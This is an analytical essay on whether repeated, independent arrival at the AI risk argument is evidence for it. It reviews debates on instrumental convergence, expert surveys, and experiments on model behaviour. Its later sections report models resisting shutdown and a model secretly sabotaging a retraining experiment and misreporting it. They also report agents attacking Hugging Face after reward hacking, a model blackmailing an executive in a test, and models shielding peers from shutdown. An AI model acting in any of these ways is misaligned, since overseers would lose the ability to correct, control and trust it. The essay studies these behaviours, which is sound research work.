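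Gallow considers an agent whose desires are chosen at random, to find out what rationality alone would lead it to do. He finds that it would be somewhat biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires, and having more choices later, but finds no general bias towards survival or resources. For example, a machine that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way. The biases can conflict, because an act that leaves more choices open may leave more to chance. Gallow says he doesn't know which would be stronger in a realistic case.

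In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney also assumes random goals, but he finds more truth in claim (4). He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival usually meets this condition, because a machine that stays on can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were off.

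But most options can't be compared so neatly. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it choose any one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and gives the other three 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
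| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please should take the first option, and the agent that is hard to please should take the second. Tarsney proves that, for this reason, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent will do if we know nothing about its goals.

Absolute power is an exception, because nearly every expected-utility agent would be tempted by the ability to bring about almost any outcome, unless it already expected to do very well or trying to get that power meant giving up a great deal. So claim (4) is most worrying if some machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which depends partly on claims (1) and (2). If future machines instead have many rivals, as people do, claim (4) predicts much less.

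Bales and colleagues point out that real machines won't have random goals, because their designers and training will influence those goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by treating the chance that people will override a machine as a disadvantage for the machine, whatever its goal is. But it concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive and not its size, which makes it "an incentive, not a prediction". We would know that both machines gain something by disabling the switch, but not whether they gain more than 0.45.

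Other critics reject parts of the claim that Gallow accepts. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If a machine stops wanting to calculate pi and starts wanting to paint, it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has, since it no longer cares about pi. One reply, quoted on the paper's LessWrong page, is that developers will probably build machines that want to preserve their goals anyway, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful machines that aren't. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support a dangerous version of his claim.

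So philosophers who start from much the same picture disagree about whether survival and fixed goals are convergent. Those who conclude that there is a danger also assume that power would benefit a machine greatly and have few downsides. The debunking explanation depends more on their sharing this assumption than on their sharing the formula.

### Do engineers build such agents?

If the picture fits real machines, it could be a truth-linked cause of the agreement. One argument that it will fit is that a machine with circular preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it has A, it will pay a cent to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again and is three cents poorer. Omohundro and Yudkowsky used arguments of this kind to suggest that capable machines will come to behave like expected-utility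 agents, because those that don't will lose out.

Tarsney is sceptical of these arguments. One reason to share his doubts is that almost anything can count as an expected-utility agent if we choose its utilities freely. A brick maximises expected utility if lying still has a utility of 1 and everything else has 0. For claim (4) to hold, a machine's utilities must also depend on future results that it can do more to bring about if it stays on.

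Training provides a better argument. Reinforcement learning trains systems to maximize average reward, which is the same formula with rewards in place of utilities. Engineers kept the method because it produced systems that could do difficult things, and they would probably have dropped it otherwise. Bales and colleagues report Joe Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are especially useful for complicated tasks, so developers may build them deliberately or training may produce them by accident. They also report Eric Drexler's reply that developers can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

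The success of the training method raises the probability that the picture fits future machines, but perhaps not by much. The reader who gave the picture a 40 percent chance of fitting might think the method had a 0.8 probability of becoming standard in AI if the picture fits and 0.5 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.6, and her confidence would rise to about 52 percent.

It doesn't rise further because a method that maximises something needn't produce a system that maximises the same thing. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people use contraception. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, so it was no longer maximising the reward it had been trained on. It may have wanted as many keys as possible, or it may have been maximising nothing and only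 acquired a habit of picking them up. Only an agent that wanted keys would have a reason to resist being switched off, since a habit doesn't require any plan for the future.

The same example supports claim (3), because the agent did something its designers didn't want. So when training fails to produce a maximiser of the intended goal, the failure may support claim (3) while weakening the usual argument for claim (4).

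### Reaching the danger without the picture

Several people came to fear machines without relying on expected utility. Wiener knew von Neumann's theory but disliked it, and in *Cybernetics* he called its perfectly intelligent and ruthless player a perversion of the facts. He based his own warnings about badly chosen purposes on machines that use feedback and learn. Lem's regulator evades its committee while trying to hold the standard of living steady, which doesn't require it to maximise anything. A shared picture of the rational agent therefore can't explain why Wiener and Lem accepted claim (3).

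Claim (4) is different, because nearly everyone who has defended it in general form used the shared picture of the rational agent. The main alternative is an argument from selection, as with Dneprov's crabs. If people find some machines harder to switch off, those machines will be the ones still running later, whether or not they planned to survive. In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition among developers could favour selfish AI systems in a similar way. Hendrycks knew the earlier literature, so he isn't an independent discoverer, but his argument could succeed even if no machine is an expected-utility agent.

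Butler reasoned from evolution. He couldn't have used the picture of the rational agent, since he wrote his first article on machines 81 years before von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. If future machines have habits instead of goals, Omohundro's derivation won't apply to them, but people may still come to depend on them as Butler described.

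## What did others who weighed the argument conclude?

Histories of AI risk record the people who thought machines might escape control. People who considered the question and saw no danger usually left no record of it. If there were many of them, the agreement among those on record is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Ten out of a thousand

Suppose the AI risk argument is unsound, but 1,000 people have written seriously about thinking machines and each had a 1 percent chance of accepting it anyway. About ten would accept it. If they worked separately, a historian could truthfully report that ten serious people had reached the same conclusion independently. She would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least five, so a list of five names would be almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

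She could learn much more from the other 990. Suppose a sound argument would have had a 2 percent chance of persuading each person, since most people find the idea outlandish whether or not the argument is sound. We should then expect 20 people to accept the argument if it is sound, and exactly ten acceptances are about 23 times more probable if it is unsound. The ten acceptances would therefore be good evidence against the argument, even though they had looked like good evidence for it.

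Nobody knows what number should replace 1,000, just as Merton didn't know how many scientists had worked on a problem and failed. The commenter who called Muehlhauser's timeline cherry-picked was in effect asking about the 990. When Muehlhauser asked about early critics, the commenter said that nobody criticises an idea before it becomes popular. Another reader urged him to take the question literally, because Muehlhauser could add early critics to the timeline only if someone found their writings.

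Muehlhauser's rule for inclusion would have excluded most critics. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists "significant novel ideas and arguments", so someone who read Butler and dismissed his argument without offering a new one would not appear. Even *The Terminator* didn't qualify when a reader suggested it, because the film had added nothing new.

At least one critic did publish before 1993, and he was very well placed to judge.

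### The programmer who lost at checkers

Wiener's main new evidence in 1960 was a checkers program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener's paper appeared in *Science* in May, and Samuel, who wasn't alarmed, replied there in September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what people put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules.

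Wiener had already rejected Samuel's premise that nothing comes out of a machine that wasn't put in. Wiener's paper, which Samuel was answering, argued that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. Samuel's own program played better checkers than he did. But Samuel had written the rules by which it learned, so in a sense he had put in everything that came out. Both men could be right, because a programmer can write every rule and still not foresee what will follow from them. Samuel's premise therefore offers little comfort, since the owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example was also ruined by what he had put in himself.

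Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions." A machine told to fetch coffee will form the subsidiary intention of reaching the kitchen, and according to claim (4), it may form the intention of staying switched on in the same way. Samuel's argument works well against a machine that develops its own desires, like Čapek's robots, but Wiener's machines didn't need such desires.

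Samuel didn't change his mind after he left IBM in 1966, which suggests that he hadn't just been defending his employer's business. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page, published while he worked there, on which "IBM experts" assure readers that electronic brains are no threat. In drafts of a review of one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) still wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified".

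By then Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. This brought him closer to accepting claim (1), though he still rejected the danger. Twenty-one years without a catastrophe are some evidence that the problem was less urgent than Wiener thought, but we can learn little from them about machines more capable than people, because none existed yet.

Samuel's objection was also old. In 1843, twenty years before Butler's first article, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built, could do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing discussed her remark in his 1950 paper, so Samuel may have read it there, or he may have thought of the objection himself, as many programmers probably have. If independent rediscovery is evidence for the AI risk argument, it should also be evidence for Samuel's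 objection.

### LeCun's machines with guardrails

The best-known critic today is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. Bengio mentions in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that he has debated the argument with LeCun many times as a friend.

LeCun has given three main reasons for rejecting the danger. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that intelligence doesn't create a desire to dominate, which evolution gave to some social animals. Pinker made much the same point, but it doesn't address a machine that seeks power only as a means. LeCun also thinks engineers can build machines that act only to satisfy the objectives people give them, including safety guardrails, and can improve these by trial and error, as they did with jet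 engines. Finally, he doubts that present methods will produce machines as intelligent as people. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still considered large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "not a viable path".

LeCun expects other methods to succeed eventually, so he isn't rejecting claim (1) here. Many researchers share his doubt about present methods. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52 percent thought human-level AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, although 22 percent thought it already existed.

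The guardrails proposal is the one that would refute claim (3) if it worked. Bengio objects that engineers can't fully specify what they want a machine to avoid, so they can give it only a goal and approximate safety rules. The machine can achieve an easy goal without breaking the rules on any interpretation, but with a hard goal it has to search for a way to satisfy both the goal and the rules. It is then likely to find loopholes, as lawyers do when a company wants to increase its profits within the letter of the law. Lem's regulator found such a loophole in the tooth medicine.

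LeCun could reply that engineers will fix each loophole as they find it. This is a good reply if the first failures are small enough to learn from, as most jet engine failures were. So he and Bengio disagree partly about how many chances people will get to fix mistakes.

### Eighty hours of discussion

A critic may not have considered the argument carefully enough. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested whether people would agree more after examining one another's arguments at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

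Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting things like elections, and the other two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls.

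| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at most cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides barely moved towards each other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

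The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how soon AI would be far ahead of people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They disagreed little about whether machines could surpass people. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, which is reasonable when every step is uncertain.

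The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

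People can study the argument for 80 hours and still put the chance of the catastrophe at about 1 in 800. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who understands the reasoning will accept its conclusion. But the study can't show how common such people are, because its organisers made the two groups the same size.

The sceptics also rejected less of the argument than the figures for 2100 suggest. The definition of existential catastrophe covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so it excluded a world in which machines ruled over billions of comfortable people. When the question covered a thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing, the groups' answers were close. The sceptics seem to have objected mainly to the claim that the disaster would be fast and final.

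Each group's members also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a peer's change of mind suggests that something surprising has happened, not because people want to fit in. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but it means that 11 people in a group don't provide 11 independent verdicts.

### What the surveys count

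A survey can count the people who reject a claim as well as those who accept it. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 percent because some people gave much higher figures. The median was 5 percent in the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which had 2,778 respondents.

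Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. Roughly half therefore thought the danger was below 10 percent. These results are very different from a timeline on which everybody agrees, but also from Dmytry's claim that the vast majority of qualified people doubted the whole idea.

However, only about 10 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied, which left 1,580 respondents after it removed those it had invited by mistake. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. If people who gave a probability of at least 10 percent were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be about 34 percent instead of 51. Even then, a third of the field would be seriously worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate its methods because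 of misunderstandings. The survey may also miss some worried people, since researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled.

The probability someone gives for an AI disaster also doesn't show which argument they accept. A researcher may expect a disaster because they think terrorists will use AI to make a virus, and still think claims (3) and (4) are nonsense. In the Cybernews poll, most respondents thought the main risks came from how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts were most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks, followed by the centralisation of power, concerns that Dubarle and Yuan would probably have shared.

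According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the expert panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel counted losses of over $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts' final verdicts weren't independent, because they saw one another's reasoning between rounds and could revise their answers.

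Support for slowing down AI is an even less direct measure of what people concluded about the argument. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone who thinks the AI risk argument is probably unsound could still support this as a precaution, in case it is sound.

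### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

People who once dismissed the danger from AI and now accept it seem especially good witnesses, because they had considered the other side. Bengio once blamed the alarm on too much science fiction, and Hinton thought the problem was decades away. Both began warning the public in 2023, when Hinton left Google so he could speak freely.

Their new evidence mostly concerned claim (1). Bengio writes that before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he and most other AI researchers had not expected such abilities for decades. Hinton said he had expected machines smarter than people to take 30 to 50 years or more, and no longer thought so.

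Hinton also gave an argument that was new to most of his audience. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies on different data, then combine the changes so that every copy gains what the others learned. People can't copy connections from one brain to another, so a teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, which is slow. Hinton also pointed out that the largest networks had far fewer connections than a brain yet stored far more facts than any person knew, which suggested that their way of learning might be better than ours. Turing had expected machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, but Hinton's copies could share what they learned without talking.

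On claims (3) and (4), both men relied mainly on older arguments. Hinton warned that a system able to set itself subgoals would soon find that more control helps with almost anything, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Bengio cites the same idea and adds that some people might deliberately give a machine the goal of preserving itself, because they would welcome machines as our successors. He also notes that engineers design how a system learns but not what it learns, which makes hidden goals hard to rule out. These arguments were in print before 2023, and Stuart Russell had been making some of them to his fellow researchers for years.

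A researcher can become much more worried without changing her opinion of the argument. Suppose that in 2020 she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that machines more capable than people would cause a catastrophe, but only a 5 percent chance of such machines before 2040. She therefore puts the chance of catastrophe by then at 2.5 percent. Because of ChatGPT, she later raises the chance of such machines before 2040 to 50 percent, and her estimate of catastrophe rises to 25 percent. Her increased worry would be good evidence that AI was improving faster than experts expected, but not that the argument is better than she used to think.

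Hinton and Bengio seem to have looked harder at the argument once it became urgent. Like Yudkowsky, they accepted it even though it implied that their life's work might be dangerous. But they already knew the argument they were checking, so they did not rediscover it.

### The same number again

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Others quickly gave their own estimates, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.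 In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*. Ten percent is also the median in the AI Impacts survey, but for a broader outcome with no deadline. Researchers who have heard the 10 percent figure may settle on it, just as biologists who expected 48 chromosomes mostly counted 48. It is also a natural figure for someone who wants to say that a danger is neither likely nor negligible.

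Language models are an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the survey question to 241 models from 33 developers. Kauk points out that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably echo training data that includes published polls of experts. Someone who has read those polls should therefore be hardly more worried after seeing the models' answers.

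### Statements from scientists, the Vatican and the UN

In 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The Center explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to help. If embarrassment had kept researchers quiet, the signatures reveal opinions that some of them already held, which a historian who counted only publications would have missed.

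In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines, one of which was that no AI system should act to unduly increase its own power and influence. China and the United States were competing over AI, so scientists in either country might have suspected the other side of exaggerating the danger to slow them down. Their agreement makes it less likely that the fear is just one country's propaganda. But the red line about power is recognisably claim (4), and by 2024 everyone at the meeting could have read Bostrom or Russell, so they may not have reached it independently.

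The warnings from institutions openly rely on what AI developers and researchers say. In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the alarm was loudest among the developers of AI and that the world should take them seriously. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, mentions an existential risk in its discussion of autonomous weapons and attributes the concern to "some AI researchers". Neither institution probably could have told if the researchers were wrong about machines, but both had judged them worth listening to. Their agreement therefore counts for a little more than that of the followers in Goldman's guru example, who believe whatever the guru says.

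None of these documents lists the people who read it and decided not to sign. LeCun didn't sign the 2023 statement, but neither did many people who never saw it, so the signatures don't show how many people weighed the argument and rejected it.

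## Is the behaviour of AI systems independent evidence?

In 1705 the astronomer Edmond Halley predicted that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in 1758, and observers saw it that December. The comet's return was better evidence than any number of opinions, so observers didn't need to ask how many astronomers had agreed with Halley or whether they had all read the same book.

The AI risk argument also leads to predictions, and researchers can now test some of them. If a machine pursues a goal its makers didn't want, or avoids being switched off so that it can finish a task, that supports claim (3) or claim (4), whoever thought of the claim first. The evidence is less direct than Halley's, because the claims matter most for machines more capable than people, and researchers can only test the machines they have. It may also be less independent, because language models learn from enormous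 amounts of text that includes the AI risk argument, while Halley's prediction couldn't have affected the comet's path.

### Refusing to stop

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 leading models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

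But the researchers had told the models to solve the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutting down mattered more. When they added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2 percent once the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

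Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With clear enough instructions, the model complied with the shutdown order in all 1,000 runs, even when the researchers told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Without the clearer instructions, it still always complied if the order came after it had handed in its answers. The researchers concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions were ambiguous, not because of a survival drive.

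A commenter on the post replied that claim (4) had never required a survival drive. This seems right, because Gemini, like Omohundro's chess robot, resisted shutdown when it would have interrupted its task but not when the task was finished. A clear instruction may work like the dislike of disobedience that led one of the two machines in the earlier example to let people switch it off. Another commenter accepted that the model had avoided shutdown to finish its task, but saw no evidence that it had learned a general habit of preserving itself. Such a habit would be more worrying, because people might not be able to remove it by rewording an instruction.

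A test by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, is more relevant to claim (3). It simulated an AI company whose researchers planned to train away some of a model's ability to report on itself. The model running the experiment could read old messages in which it had objected and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of these it hid what it had done. In one run it replaced data needed for the training with zeros, reported that everything had gone normally, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions. Ten other models often interfered openly but never secretly in 200 runs.

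### Washoe and the water bird

In the 1970s many researchers believed that apes were learning language. A chimpanzee called Washoe had learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped to get the same results with a chimpanzee called Nim, went through recordings of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

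Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on whether AI systems "scheme" risks repeating these mistakes. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks proper control conditions, and describes models in words that assume they have intentions. In one well-known study, the researchers told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs", so it is not surprising that it broke other rules.

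The test with Gemini 3.1 Pro is open to some of these objections. The model read that it had already objected to the experiment, so we can't tell whether it would have objected by itself. Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adjusted this one while trying it on models including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion doesn't obviously explain the sabotage, but there are too few runs to tell.

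These tests also don't show that a model has a lasting goal. Grok 4's resistance fell from 72 percent to 2 percent after changes to its instructions. Somebody who wants to stay alive doesn't stop wanting it because a sentence in her instructions has changed, so the resistance looks more like a misjudgment about which instruction takes priority. Thorstad adds that nothing in the shutdown test could have caused serious harm, so it doesn't show that a model would resist if its actions were leading to a catastrophe.

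### An incident nobody staged

The objection that researchers contrived the scenario is much weaker for an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of them, or agents, which it meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. They seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how an automatic scorer would mark their work.

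Nobody had told the agents to do this or written a story to tempt them into it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, as a main cause. This kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model, and the training had reinforced it. This is good evidence for claim (3). Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and gathered information and access that might help the whole group, as we would expect from claim (4).

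The incident is weaker evidence of lasting goals. Some agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to join. One that had hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to. Because agents in the same situation behaved so differently, the attack is hard to attribute to a single fixed goal. The 700 were also a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, although many of the others may never have found the messages. And the agents were working without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

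Smaller cases suggest that the July incident wasn't a one-off. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a password-like token. Anthropic says the consequences were minimal. These cases make it hard to argue that models misbehave only when researchers set a trap for them.

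### The models have read the argument

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model read that an executive who was having an affair planned to take it offline, and it threatened to reveal the affair. Models did this in up to 96 percent of scenarios, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*.

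In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) later looked for the cause. They think the model treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, and that it "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. When Anthropic announced the result, Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky (Thubron 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Musk added that he might be partly to blame himself.

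Musk was joking, but if he was right, the AI risk argument helped to produce the behaviour that seems to confirm it. Similarly, a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make the bank fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. The rumour was then true, but this doesn't show that the person who started it knew anything about the bank's accounts.

The Next Web (2026) points out that blackmail does the same damage even if the AI is only playing the part of an evil AI. Behaviour learned from stories can therefore support claim (3), since the AI is still doing something its makers didn't want. But it can't show that the writers who predicted the behaviour reasoned well, and the rediscovery argument is about their reasoning.

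Invented numbers can show how much this matters for claim (4). Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that capable machines resist shutdown to protect their goals, regardless of what they have read. Suppose also that a machine that has read nothing about AI would resist with probability 0.8 if this is true and 0.1 if it isn't. If she sees such a machine resist, the likelihood ratio is 8 and her confidence rises to 67 percent. For a machine that has read hundreds of stories about rebellious computers, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio is 1.5, and her confidence rises only to 27 percent.

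### Changing what a model reads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such texts directly. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed about 9 percent of the text, including most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added about 1 percent of artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems misbehaved in the documents for one version and behaved well in those for the other.

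They then gave each version 4,174 questions with a choice of two actions. In one question, an AI that is designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
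|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI cut the bad choices by about a third on one set of questions and by nearly half on the other. Adding more text about misbehaving AI had a small effect on the questions it covered and none on the rest, perhaps because the web already contains plenty of such text. A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so even picking it 51 percent of the time doesn't show a strong tendency to misbehave.

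Developers usually give a model further training in how to treat users. After this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the version whose training included text about well-behaved AI. But the version trained on extra text about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later, in which case Yudkowsky's essays might even have helped make models better behaved.

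The study doesn't show whether essays or films matter more, because the filter removed both. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, they only chose between written answers, and the researchers trained each version once. Another language model wrote the questions from books, articles and interviews about AI safety, so the test came from the same literature whose influence it was measuring.

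Kutasov and colleagues report evidence from a much more capable model. Extra training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. This shows that stories can improve a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Training Claude instead on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced misconduct almost to zero without any stories.

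What a model reads may also affect how it behaves after it has learned to cheat. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that had learned to exploit their rewards began to misbehave in other ways. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the models read documents that broke the association between this sort of cheating and being bad. So even if rewards caused the cheating behind the July incident, the agents' reading may have influenced how far they went.

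### Machines that had read nothing

About a decade ago, a system that learned from rewards alone steered its boat in circles to collect points, which OpenAI recalls as an early case of reward hacking. It was not trained on text, so it could not have picked up this behaviour from written arguments about AI risk. The same is true of the systems that kept picking up useless shields or collected keys and ignored the chests. The researchers who noticed this behaviour may well have read Wiener, but the boat would have gone in circles whether or not they had. Summerfield and colleagues have doubts about scheming, but they accept that there is a large literature on systems that went wrong because their rewards were badly specified.

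These older systems therefore support claim (3) independently of the AI risk argument. They are much weaker evidence for claim (4), since the boat's controller had no off switch and could not have planned around one.

A better test of claim (4) would use a machine that can make plans but was never trained on text about dangerous AI. Such a machine is hard to build because language models get much of their ability from their training text. Removing everything about AI from that text wouldn't be enough, since models could still learn from what people write about their own plots and loyalties. In April 2026, University of California researchers reported that models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), one possible explanation is that the models had learned the human habit of protecting friends and even strangers.

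The closest test so far is the model that Tice and colleagues trained with most text about AI removed. It still chose the bad action in 22 to 31 percent of cases, but it was too small for anyone to test whether it would act on such choices over a long task. If a far more capable model trained with the same text removed resisted shutdown, the reader in the example could raise her confidence to 67 percent, and if it didn't resist, she should lower it to about 5 percent. The Decoder reports that METR has said removing parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes would help investigators explain incidents like the one in July. Doing so would be expensive, since even the small models took about 20,000 hours each on a powerful chip.

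### Several copies of the morning paper

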